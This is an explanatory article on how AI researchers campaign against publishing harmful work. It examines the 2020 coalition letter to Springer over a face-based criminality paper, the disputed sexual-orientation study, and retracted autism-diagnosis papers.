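# Collective action by researchers against publishing harmful AI work, and whether it changes research

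## What counts as collective action against a paper, and how its effect can be measured

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes try to stop the publication of work they consider harmful, or to limit who can use it. They have signed open letters, asked publishers to withdraw papers, written ethics rules into conference requirements and agreed to pause whole lines of experiment. Collective action here means a joint public demand, refusal or rule by researchers. It does not include ordinary editorial work, such as a reviewer recommending rejection on ethical grounds and an editor agreeing, even if many colleagues share their view.

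Collective action against papers is part of a wider history of organising in AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of campaigning by people who work in AI, directed at their employers, their governments and one another. Belfield attributed the campaigns' successes to a coherent shared culture and to bargaining power, since companies were competing for a small supply of specialists. Researchers have a different source of power over conferences and journals, which need them as authors and reviewers and whose reputations depend largely on what researchers think of them.

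Criticism of a paper counts as collective action only when it comes with a demand, such as a letter asking the publisher to withdraw the paper. An article that only argues the paper is wrong is normal science. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) used the same test to choose its 43 cases of people challenging AI systems. It included only cases in which somebody made a specific demand of an identifiable party, and left out manifestos and scholarly critiques.

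### How AI research gets published

Machine learning researchers commonly begin by posting a paper online as a preprint, before or without peer review. Most use the server arXiv, where volunteer moderators check scope and basic scholarly standards but do not review the science. Scientific American, in *ArXiv.org Reaches a Milestone and a Reckoning*, reported that papers typically appear there within a day, while journals often take half a year or more. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review, because of a surge in such papers, many of them AI-generated. The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers.

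The next step is usually a conference, which in machine learning has the prestige that journals have in other fields. NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems and one of the largest in AI, describes the process in its *Main Track Handbook*. Authors submit an anonymous paper with a checklist that covers research ethics and societal impact, among other things. A preprint does not count against them. Technical reviewers assess the paper, and more senior researchers called area chairs weigh the reviews. Either may attach an ethics flag, which sends the paper to a separate ethics committee for comment. That committee cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. The conference can also revoke a paper's published status later.

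Journals work similarly but more slowly, with an editor in place of the chairs. Releasing code, data or a trained model is a separate decision, made mostly by the authors. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide this decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that their reasons for not doing so are often practical or commercial.

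Others can intervene anywhere along this route, but the early points are the strongest. A funder can refuse money, and an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, can refuse permission. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that a conference acts later, because researchers have finished the project by the time they submit. Protest from outside tends to come later still. NeurIPS requires its reviewers to keep submissions confidential, so outsiders can hardly object until the researchers publicise the work, and by then part of what the objectors hope to prevent may have happened.

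### The instruments

An open letter states an objection and a demand and is signed by many people. Researchers used one in 2020 against a paper claiming to predict criminality from faces. A retraction campaign asks a publisher to formally withdraw a published paper, though the publisher may issue only an expression of concern, a notice that the paper is in doubt. A mandatory statement is a discussion of consequences that all authors must write to submit their work. The best-known kind is the broader impact statement, a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society.

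In an ethics review, separate reviewers with expertise in ethics, law or a related field assess a flagged submission. In a voluntary pause, researchers agree to stop a type of experiment for a time, as bird-flu researchers did after the contested papers of 2011. Under restricted access, the findings are public but only approved users can get the data or the model. Statements and ethics reviews count as collective action, though they look more like administration than protest, because a research community imposes them on itself through its own conference.

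### Two reasons for blocking a paper

The first reason is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Suppose a group trains a model to produce commands that a common make of hospital infusion pump accepts as genuine, and publishes the code. Because the method works, a reader with bad intentions can now use it to stop a pump.

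Bostrom expressly sets aside the harm done by false information, but many objections to AI papers concern that kind of harm. Suppose a second group claims its software can tell from a recorded job interview which applicants will steal from their employer. The claim is false, and the software has only learned regional accents from a badly built dataset. A company can still sell it on the strength of a peer-reviewed paper, and people with certain accents will lose jobs. This is harm through legitimacy, in which publication lends scientific standing to a claim or practice. An accurate method with an objectionable purpose can gain standing in the same way.

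Once the pump paper is posted as a preprint, blocking its publication does almost nothing to contain the hazard. The arXiv help page *Withdrawing an article* states that authors cannot completely remove a paper once the server has announced it. A withdrawal adds a new version giving the reason, but the full text of earlier versions stays available. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), biology's main servers have similar rules and make exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances. A conference that rejects the pump paper therefore keeps nothing from an attacker, unless the preprint left out the code. Control over an information hazard has to come before posting, through a pause, a review of the project or restricted access.

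The value of a delay is disputed. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the sceptical view that another group with enough motivation will develop and release the same thing. They also give a reply from computer security, which is that a delay can matter if somebody uses it to build defences.

In the interview case, the preprint does less damage to the objectors' cause because the seller wants to name a respected venue in a brochure, and a rejection prevents that even if the text is online. This is true only to the extent that buyers and journalists know the difference between a preprint and a reviewed paper. If they don't, a press release from the authors' university may provide all the credibility the seller needs.

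Whether objectors should speak publicly also depends on which of the two reasons they have. A bad claim loses standing when many experts openly explain what is wrong with it, so a public letter suits the interview paper. For the pump paper, a letter could do more harm than silence. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already public. He also warns that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an adversary infers that the secret is valuable.

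Critics of such campaigns call many of them censorship. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) use that word for obstructing ideas "for reasons other than low scientific quality". Many of them worry that science is becoming more censorious. They accept that weighing harm may be reasonable where the danger is extreme, tangible and demonstrable, as with pandemics, but object to journals that claim the power to reject work over unspecified harm to social groups.

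Under their definition, rejecting the interview paper because its dataset is bad is not a problem. But the same people often say a paper is both unsound and harmful, and Clark and colleagues argue that reviewers tend to exaggerate flaws in findings they dislike. A defender of the letter can answer that a paper deserves a closer reading if its errors would make people lose their jobs. This justifies stricter scrutiny, provided that reviewers apply the same standard to results they like when the stakes are similar.

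### Five levels of effect

A campaign can succeed in one respect and fail in every other, so its effect needs judging at five separate levels:

1. the paper kept out of the venue, meaning the journal, conference or book series that decides whether to publish it;
2. the work kept out of circulation, so that people who want it cannot easily get it;
3. the venue's rules changed, so that later papers meet different conditions;
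4. the authors' project changed, whether they drop it, redesign it or merely rename it;
5. the field's direction changed, so that researchers as a whole study different things.

Campaigns do not always reach the numbered outcomes in order. A venue may change its rules while the paper that provoked the change stays in print. Pi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they sorted outcomes into relief for individuals, changes to the system, structural reform, and little or no result. Broad changes sometimes came before any individual got relief, and many gains were partial or reversible.

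They explain why some challenges succeed. Cases ended quickly when the harm was tangible and the institution had an easy alternative. They stalled when the harm was still in the future and the demand touched the institution's core interests. Objections to a paper nearly always concern future harm, but a conference loses very little by dropping one paper. If the same pattern holds in publishing, the first level should be the easiest to reach and the fifth the hardest.

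Retraction shows how much the first two levels can differ. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) studied 335 retracted journal articles about AI and found a median of 550 days between publication and retraction. About half had been cited more than is usual in their field. The most common reason for retraction was compromised peer review. The study does not list harm to society as a reason, but many retraction notices were vague and the study excluded conference papers.

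*Self-correction in science* compared retracted papers with similar ones still in good standing and found that retraction cut citations by more than half in the following years but did not end them. Some of the remaining citations may be warnings, but *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* reports that 74% of later citations to 25 retracted papers by one anaesthesiologist did not clearly state that the work had been retracted.

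### Would it have happened anyway?

A rejection that follows a protest is weak evidence that the protest worked, because selective venues reject most of what they receive. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* shows that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, accepted 1,575 of 4,955 submissions in 2023, or just under 32%. If protest letters made rejection certain for 100 average submissions, about 68 would have been rejected anyway, so the letters would account for only about 32 of the rejections, and fewer if the papers were weak to begin with. A letter against an already accepted paper gives much better evidence, because venues seldom reverse an acceptance unprompted.

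The venue's stated reasons do not settle the question either. Clark and colleagues cite a study by Ceci and others in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards justified the rejections with reasonable concerns, such as small samples, but did not apply those concerns consistently.

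A proper estimate of a protest's effect requires many comparable papers. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had no randomised trial to draw on, so they used ICLR records to estimate whether posting a preprint early helps a paper get accepted. They found at most a small effect. Protests against papers are far too rare for that method. Clark and colleagues propose that journals keep a shared record of every serious call for retraction, and that researchers submit manuscripts with identical methods but different results to see which ones editors reject. Until somebody does this on a large scale, judgements about single campaigns have to rest on timing, documents and what happened to similar papers.

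The second difficulty is displacement, because a rejected paper can go elsewhere and the move is hard to see. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if its authors opt in within two weeks, and tells reviewers not to look for a resubmission's earlier reviews. For *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 participants in machine-learning peer review. More than 80% supported releasing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% supported releasing rejected manuscripts, and many feared that a known rejection would bias the next reviewers. Keeping rejections private protects authors from that bias, but it also means that a second venue may never learn why the first rejected the paper.

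Work can also go unpublished and continue inside a company. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) lists this as a drawback of closure, because open publication gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are doing.

Protest also draws attention to a paper. Clark and colleagues sort the results of suppression into success, conflict and backfire. In a conflict, part of the public concludes that experts have discredited the work, while others conclude that experts have silenced it. In a backfire, the work gains readers or standing. Download and citation counts don't show whether readers came for the rebuttal or the method. Every extra reader increases the risk from an information hazard, but when the harm comes from legitimacy, the effect of extra readers depends on what they take away.

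### One invented case, level by level

In the interview software example, the authors post a preprint in May and submit the paper to a conference that accepts a third of its submissions. In July, 600 researchers sign a letter asking the conference to reject it, and in September the conference does. At the first level, the campaign has got what it asked for, but an average paper would have had about a two-in-three chance of rejection anyway.

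It has achieved little at the second level. The preprint is still up, and its downloads rose from 200 to 9,000 in the week of the letter. The following spring, an engineering journal with no ethics review publishes the paper, and the company quotes the journal instead.

The conference then adopts a rule that authors who predict personal traits from voices must justify the trait they claim to measure. This is a gain at the third level, and the signatories can take credit for it if the committee began drafting after July. If minutes from March contain the same wording, the signatories can claim little of the credit. At the fourth level, only the vocabulary has changed, because the researchers stop writing about theft but predict "conscientiousness" from the same recordings in their next paper.

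Measuring the fifth level requires a comparison with a similar topic. For example, researchers might publish 40 papers a year on reading character from voices before the letter and 44 a year three years afterwards. Over the same period, papers on recognising emotion in speech might grow from 100 a year to 180. At that rate the character papers would have reached 72 a year, so although their number rose, it fell 28 short. If a search for newer terms then finds 20 more papers a year that do the same task but call it predicting conscientiousness, the shortfall drops to eight. This estimate assumes that the two topics would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

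## The 2020 letter against a paper claiming to predict criminality from faces

Before the paper that provoked the letter of June 2020, critics had objected to two other face-analysis papers, and both circulated anyway. In 2016 two engineers claimed that software could tell criminals from other people by their photographs. A year later two Stanford researchers claimed that it could tell gay people from straight people. Many critics saw both papers as a return to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character or other inner traits from the face. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian doctor, brought physiognomy into criminology in the nineteenth century, when he studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and concluded that criminality is inborn. Later scholars rejected his work partly because he had no valid control group of comparable law-abiding people.

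### Two papers that survived their critics

The engineers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, posted their preprint in November 2016 and later added a reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). They had trained four classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories, on photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. Police had published or supplied the photographs of 730 criminals. A web crawler had collected the other 1,126, mostly official portraits from the websites of organisations such as law firms. The best classifier sorted about 89.5% of the faces correctly. Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected to refute physiognomy but had found evidence for it instead. They reported that criminals had more sharply curved upper lips, eyes set closer together and a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth.

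*Criminal machine learning*, by the teachers of a university course named Calling Bullshit, gave a simpler explanation. When people smile, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens, which alters two of those three measurements. People smile in promotional portraits but seldom in official identity photographs, so the software may only have learned which collection a picture came from. The teachers also pointed out that the criminals in the data were people whom courts had convicted. Studies of jury trials suggest that unattractive defendants are convicted more often, so even a real signal in the faces might reflect the effect of appearance on verdicts rather than a link between faces and crime.

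Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese colleagues saw the non-criminal faces as more relaxed, not as smiling. They also reported that when they labelled the faces at random, no classifier did better than chance. That check addresses overfitting, the error of memorising a small set of examples, but it cannot detect a difference between the two collections of photographs. If one kind of office took the criminals' pictures and another took the rest, a classifier could learn that difference from the true labels but not from random ones. Wu and Zhang conceded that they had not controlled for social class, and that taking a court conviction as the truth was "a serious oversight".

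Wu and Zhang also tried to calm fears by calculating that a man flagged by their classifier would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. By their figures, 0.36% of the population are criminals, and the classifier catches 89% of criminals and wrongly flags 7% of other men. Among 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 innocent men. They opposed any practical use of the method, but their figures give reason to worry about police use, since officers would stop about 22 innocent men for every criminal. The paper was a preprint, so critics had no editor to petition, and it stayed online.

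The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) owns, had already accepted Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's paper on predicting sexual orientation from faces when The Economist reported on it in September 2017. As KQED reported in *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, they began with 130,741 photographs from a US dating site and kept 35,326 clear pictures of 14,776 people, half of them gay and half straight according to their own profiles. Existing face-recognition software turned each face into a set of numbers, and a model learned to predict orientation from the numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. For women, the model scored 71% and human judges 54%. With five photographs of each person,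 the model's scores rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

These scores are for choosing between two people, one of whom is known to be gay, which is much easier than picking gay people out of a crowd. In their *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the five-photograph model ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. A random 100 would include seven gay men on average.

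The advocacy groups Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD called Wang and Kosinski's study "junk science" that others could use to expose gay people around the world (AlterNet, 2017). They objected that it left out people of colour and bisexual and transgender people. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell concentrated on the science in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed, for instance, that the study's average face of a straight woman seemed to have eyeshadow. They also argued that camera angle could explain apparent differences in bone structure, since a selfie taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead.

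Kosinski and Wang agreed that the groups differed in grooming. They had themselves noticed that lesbians wore less eye makeup, and that lesbians and straight men wore more baseball caps. They replied that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and above 60% for women, and that the model did about as well on Facebook pictures. But camera angle also changes the outline, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their better reply is that a difference due entirely to grooming would still threaten privacy. That would justify their warning about privacy, but not their claim that the results strongly support a theory tracing sexual orientation to hormones in the womb, which requires the differences to be in the face itself.

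After the outcry, Shinobu Kitayama, one of the journal's editors, confirmed to The Outline that the paper was under ethical review (*That study on artificially intelligent "gaydar" is now under ethical review*). According to Inside Higher Ed, the questions concerned copyright in the public photographs and how Stanford's institutional review board had assessed the project. Some observers thought the review threatened academic freedom because it followed a public backlash. The APA finished the review within weeks and decided to publish the paper, which appeared in 2018.

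Kosinski defended the study as a warning. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, Kosinski (2017) wrote that governments and companies already used such technology and that the public seemed unaware of the risk. He and Wang said they had used only standard tools and so had given no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. As a precedent, they noted that Facebook had stopped showing "Likes" publicly by default within weeks of Kosinski's 2013 paper on what Likes reveal. Their defence is a reasonable answer to the worry that publishing spreads dangerous information, as long as the finding is true and the people at risk do not already know about the danger. One critic replied that queer artists and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had already been studying it.

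Doubts about the finding itself surfaced later. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), includes extracts from an anonymous reanalysis of data the two authors had shared. The analysts reshuffled the records, reran the selection procedure and got accuracy scores below 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and the paper reports 0.81 and 0.71. Gelman had not run the code himself, and he doubted that the analysts had thought of every possible explanation. A reshuffling error that separated faces from their labels would also push the scores towards chance, and Kosinski and Wang cite two teams that they say replicated the study with independent data. The dispute remains open, and the APA's review does not settle it because that review dealt with ethics paperwork.

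### The Harrisburg paper and the order of events

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania issued a press release about software that it said could tell from a picture of a face whether someone was a criminal, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (Improbable Research, 2020) reproduces the text. Two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian, developed the software with Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student who had served in the New York police. The release said their paper, "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing", would appear in a forthcoming book series from the academic publisher Springer. Ashby said the aim was to produce tools for "crime prevention, law enforcement, and military applications", and that the next step was to find partners.

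Outsiders had little to judge the study by except the press release. Techdirt complained in *Harrisburg University Researchers Claim Their 'Unbiased' Facial Recognition Software Can Identify Potential Criminals* (2020) that the release had no link to any underlying research. One biometrics executive called the study "audaciously wrong" in a discussion that Biometric Update reported in *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face*, and the director of an industry trade association compared the idea to phrenology and astrology. The university deleted the release after people ridiculed it on Twitter. Ashby told Vice, for *University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*, that a more detailed release would follow, but in June VentureBeat found that the "new" release was identical to the old one.

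The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of researchers and practitioners, then wrote to Springer's editorial committee. Its letter had three demands, which Legal IT Insider quoted in *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*:

1. Springer's reviewers should publicly rescind the offer to publish the study and explain the criteria they had used to evaluate it.
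2. Springer should condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its own part in encouraging such work.
3. All publishers should refrain from publishing similar studies.

The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when VentureBeat and Vice reported on it, and about 1,700 when Legal IT Insider did. The signers included professors from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and staff of Google and Microsoft.

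Springer soon announced that it would not publish the paper, and many readers could have taken this for a victory. The dates suggest otherwise:

- **16 June:** the series editor decided to reject the final paper, according to Springer.
- **22 June:** the editor told the authors, again according to Springer. The coalition's letter bears the same date.
- **23 June:** the letter appeared online, according to Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research*, and Springer said on Twitter that it would not publish the paper.
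- **25 June:** Springer gave VentureBeat the two earlier dates and said that it had never accepted the paper.

If Springer's account is right, the letter's signatories demanded that it withdraw an offer it had never made, six days after the editor had rejected the paper. Springer has the most to gain from this account and kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot check that the editor decided on 16 June. The university had announced that the paper would appear in the series. Both accounts could be true if the conference had accepted the paper but the series editor had not yet ruled on it. Springer did say that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer would publish.

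The criticism in May is more likely to have made a difference, because it came about six weeks before the decision. An editor who had seen the ridicule could have read the paper more carefully or sent it to tougher reviewers. But a weak paper might have been rejected anyway, and we cannot tell from Springer's statement which happened. The ridicule was also not collective action in the sense used here, because it came from people separately mocking a press release. The letter may have led Springer to announce its decision sooner, which at least kept the university from continuing to advertise a Springer publication.

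It is less clear what the authors did next. The university said that they were "updating the paper to address concerns raised", which meant they had promised to revise the work but not to stop it. The university and one author refused to comment to MIT Technology Review for *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), and the university would not release a copy of the paper. Withholding the text limited its circulation more than any rejection could have, but it also prevented anyone from testing the 80% figure.

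### Whether crime records can measure criminality

The coalition's organisers were more concerned with the kind of work the paper represented than with the paper itself. Theodora Dryer, one of the letter's authors, told MIT Technology Review that the paper was "not unique whatsoever". They argued that crime records measure policing, so no model trained on them can measure criminality. Publication by a respected house lends such models legitimacy, they said, so publishers should refuse the whole class of work.

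To illustrate the claim about records, suppose that 100 people shoplift in each of two equally large districts, but the police patrol one more heavily and arrest 40 people there and 10 in the other. A model trained on these arrests learns to treat people from the first district as four times as criminal. If the districts differ in racial make-up, the model can learn this pattern from faces. Testing it on more arrest records will seem to confirm the result because those records are skewed in the same way. The signatories concluded that no system can predict criminality without racial bias, since the category itself is biased.

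Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, support much of this from within computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Police take a mugshot when they arrest someone, before any court has ruled, and the guide to one widely used US mugshot collection does not contain the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty". Bowyer and colleagues also imagine five photographs of one person, taken before any thought of crime, after planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. A developer would have to decide which to label criminal, and any choice implies either that the person was born criminal or that a plan, an act or a verdict altered the face. What counts as a crime also varies. Marijuana, for example, is legal in some US states but illegal under federal law.

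Wu and Zhang responded to this kind of objection by writing that statistical methods can correct for errors in labels, and that trained experts could ensure that legal decisions ignore the accused's appearance. But correcting the labels requires knowing who really committed the crimes, and the records don't show this.

A stronger reply is that records are better for some crimes than for others. Police find out about most killings but very little drug use, so the skew should be smaller for homicide. This is true, but a conviction is still uncertain evidence of guilt. According to figures cited by Bowyer and colleagues, 49% of people exonerated of manslaughter had pleaded guilty. This shows that guilty pleas can be false, but it doesn't measure how often convictions are wrong. Even with better records, the puzzle of the five photographs would remain.

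So the premise holds against any claim to read criminality from a face, but it doesn't rule out studying faces and court records together. A researcher could use both to ask whether courts treat some faces more harshly. After critics raised social class, Wu and Zhang speculated that their own result might point to such an injustice. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Cornell University study that took all its photographs from one source and found that people could pick out the convicted at slightly better than chance. Its author warned against using the result in criminal justice. Work like this treats a conviction as a decision by a court, as the coalition does.

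The premise also doesn't apply to Wang and Kosinski's paper. Its labels came from what people said about themselves on a dating site, not from police records, so objections to it need a different basis.

### Whether publication lends legitimacy

The signatories wrote that circulation by a major publisher would be a significant step towards legitimising and applying "repeatedly debunked" research. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT who also helped write the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it." The harm they describe comes from making the research seem legitimate, so it can occur even if the software doesn't work.

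The Harrisburg release supports this argument. It named Springer's series and quoted Ashby saying he was looking for partners, so a police department reading it could reasonably have supposed that experts had approved the method. Bowyer and colleagues also expect demand from employers. They point out that some companies already use personality software for the first round of job screening, and they expect employers worried about theft to want a criminality score as well.

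However, the press release spread without the paper being published. Journalists repeated the 80% figure in May, relying on the university's name. The promised Springer volume did not impress the biometrics industry, which knows the subject. Publication probably matters most to buyers who are neither journalists nor specialists, but this case does not show how many such buyers there are or what persuades them.

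A journal's prestige can also help people who warn against this kind of research. Kosinski relied on the prestige of a leading psychology journal to get his warning heard. Bowyer and colleagues analyzed a different criminality paper partly because it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal from a well-regarded publisher, so they could assume that the editor and reviewers had believed it. Because that paper was public, they could study how the dataset was built and show where it failed. Nobody could do that for the Harrisburg paper. Rejecting a paper keeps a bad method from gaining credibility, but it also makes a detailed refutation less likely.

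### Whether publishers should refuse the whole class of work

The most common objection to a blanket refusal to publish is that it restricts academic freedom. Clark and colleagues make a version of this objection when they complain about rejections over unspecified harm. The coalition can reply that it specified the harm, and that its first complaint was about unsound science. It can also reply that authors refused by a publisher can still post a preprint. The preprint reply works for a demand on one publisher, but the letter asked all publishers to refuse. That would leave such authors with no peer-reviewed venue, and a mistake about which papers to refuse would be hard to correct.

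It is difficult to decide where to draw the line. The signatories objected to any computational study that claims to detect or predict criminality from biometric data, criminal justice records or both. Read literally, this includes statistical tools that use a person's record, without any photograph, to estimate whether he or she will be arrested again. Criminologists argue about those tools too, but that argument differs from the dispute over physiognomy.

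Read literally, a ban could even cover the refutation by Bowyer and colleagues, who trained a criminal classifier to show how the illusion of predicting criminality from faces arises. They took 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 ordinary photographs from a well-known collection of web faces, and trained a simple model on 60% of the pictures. It classified 95.86% of the remaining 40% correctly. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection, almost none of whose subjects could be criminals, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The model had learned to tell the collections of photographs apart. An editor applying a ban would have to exempt this experiment and decide which purposes justify an exemption.

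Bowyer and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which reviewers would reject any paper that uses machine learning to label images if the images for each label come from entirely different sources. A reviewer can apply this rule by reading the description of the data, without judging the purpose of the research or taking a view of the police. For researchers who still think criminality can be predicted from faces, they suggest fairer tests, such as using pairs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record.

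| Paper | Source of the labels | Would the separate-sources rule exclude it? | Does the argument about crime records apply? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhang, 2016 | Police and court records | Yes | Yes | Stayed online as a preprint |
| Wang and Kosinski, 2018 | People's own dating profiles | No | No | Published after a second look |
| Hashemi and Hall, 2020 | Mugshots | Yes | Yes | Published, then retracted |
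| Harrisburg group, 2020 | Not public | Unknown | Yes, if the labels came from crime records | Rejected |

Bowyer and colleagues criticised a paper by Hashemi and Hall, in the Springer-owned *Journal of Big Data*, that reported 97% accuracy in telling criminals from non-criminals. Every criminal face was a printed mugshot rephotographed with a single model of camera, while the other faces came from five collections of pictures of live people. The files also differed in format, and Hashemi and Hall had converted only the non-criminal pictures from colour. They mentioned that the conditions differed and suggested that this "might have slightly contributed" to the result. The reviewers approved the paper despite this disclosure, so the case bears on whether ordinary peer review is enough.

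Springer's book reviewers apparently did better with the Harrisburg paper a few months later. Peer review for validity can therefore stop this kind of work, but one publisher reached opposite results in the same year, which is a good reason to write down the separate-sources rule. For criminality, that rule and the problem of defining the label would exclude most of what the coalition wanted to exclude, without an editor having to weigh social harm.

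Predicting sexual orientation from faces is a harder case than predicting criminality. Both groups in Wang and Kosinski's main sample came from the same site, and the labels are as reliable as what people said about themselves. If later work confirms the result, critics could not reject the paper as invalid. They would have to argue that a true finding is too dangerous to publish, even though the study used standard tools and public pictures. The objection from academic freedom is strongest in this case, but the danger is also greatest, since some governments punish homosexuality with death. Restricting who may collect and search photographs of faces would protect the people at risk more than a journal's refusal would, because anyone with the same tools could repeat the work.

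### What Springer did, and what researchers went on to publish

Springer granted only a small part of what the coalition asked. It confirmed that it would not publish the paper but declined to explain the reviewers' reasoning, which the same demand had called for. When VentureBeat reported Springer's Twitter statement, the company had not said what it would do about the other demands, and its fuller statement two days later did not address them. The signatories told MIT Technology Review that they would keep pressing for both.

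The retraction of Hashemi and Hall's paper came closest to a wider concession. Hashemi and Hall retracted it themselves, and their *Retraction Note* (2020) gives only one reason, that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using human biometric data. The note does not mention the mismatched photographs or the idea of reading criminality from a face, so it gives later editors no reason to refuse a similar study that has ethics approval. The letter's part in the retraction is uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues submitted their critique on 4 June, before the letter, and learned of the agreement to retract while their own paper was under review.

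Events outside publishing make it even harder to isolate the letter's effect. It appeared during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, after IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had all ended or partly suspended their face-recognition products in the week of 8 June. Editors who became more cautious about research on faces and crime that summer had several reasons, including the letter.

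Caution either faded or did not spread far. In September 2020 *Nature Communications*, from the same publishing group, published a paper that used machine learning on painted portraits to track trustworthiness through history. Critics protested at once, and eight days after publication the editors added a note saying they were considering the criticisms. They were still considering them almost two years later, The Debrief reported in *No, Machine Learning Can't Predict Trustworthiness Based on Faces*. Other groups published papers that claimed to diagnose autism from children's photographs or to recognise ethnicity.

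Research on predicting criminality also continued. *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection* (Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal of computer science and network security, returned to the Harrisburg group's question. This one paper shows only that the topic survived. Finding out whether the letter slowed such research would require counting similar papers before and after 2020 and comparing the trend with the growth of face analysis in general.

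In 2021 Kosinski reported in *Scientific Reports*, also a Springer Nature journal, that face-recognition software could tell a liberal from a conservative in 72% of pairs. He again presented the result as a warning about privacy. In 2025 four economists, Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue, used AI to estimate the personalities of 96,000 business-school graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. They found that the estimates predicted pay, seniority and job changes.

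The coalition's argument about crime records does not apply to either study, because the data on political views came from the participants and the data on careers came from their employment histories. A critic of the LinkedIn study has to ask instead whether the photographs reveal personality or only what employers reward, such as good looks, expensive clothes and a professional photographer. If employers reward a certain kind of face, the software will predict careers accurately, and a company that uses it for hiring will repeat that preference.

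## The retraction of papers that diagnosed autism from children's photographs

The 2020 letter to Springer concerned software said to read criminality from faces. Over the following years, Springer's parent group, Springer Nature, published dozens of papers claiming that software could recognise autism in photographs of children. In November 2025 it began to retract 38 publications that all relied on one collection of faces, which a retired engineer had copied from websites.

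### A dataset with unchecked labels

The engineer Gerald Piosenka made the collection in 2019 from "websites devoted to the subject of autism", according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. He posted it on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. It held more than 2,900 children's faces, half of them labelled autistic and half not. According to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026), Tim Kersjes, who leads research-integrity cases at Springer Nature, said the faces not labelled autistic came from across the internet.

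Nobody had checked the children's diagnoses. Clinicians diagnose autism by assessing behaviour, and a photograph on an autism website could show a patient's sister or a child model. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody could confirm whether any of the children were autistic without identifying them.

The photographs were also used without consent. When a Kaggle user raised the problem, Piosenka replied that the pictures were already public, and asked "how can one be more ethical than to try to foster early detection". Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, answered that families who put a picture online have not agreed to its use in research. Some researchers instead cited a public-domain notice attached to a version of the dataset. An advocacy blogger objected in Autism Answers Back's *Faces as Biomarkers,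 Children as Datasets* that this treats a licence as a person's consent. Such a notice waives only copyright, which Piosenka probably did not hold, since he had not taken the photographs.

Beary, Hadsell and colleagues (2020), one of the first groups to use the data, disclosed most of its faults in *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning*. They wrote that they had not verified which children were autistic, that the children's ages were a problem, and that some photographs appeared in both the training and the test data. They still reported 94.6% accuracy and proposed that doctors could diagnose autism from a picture alone.

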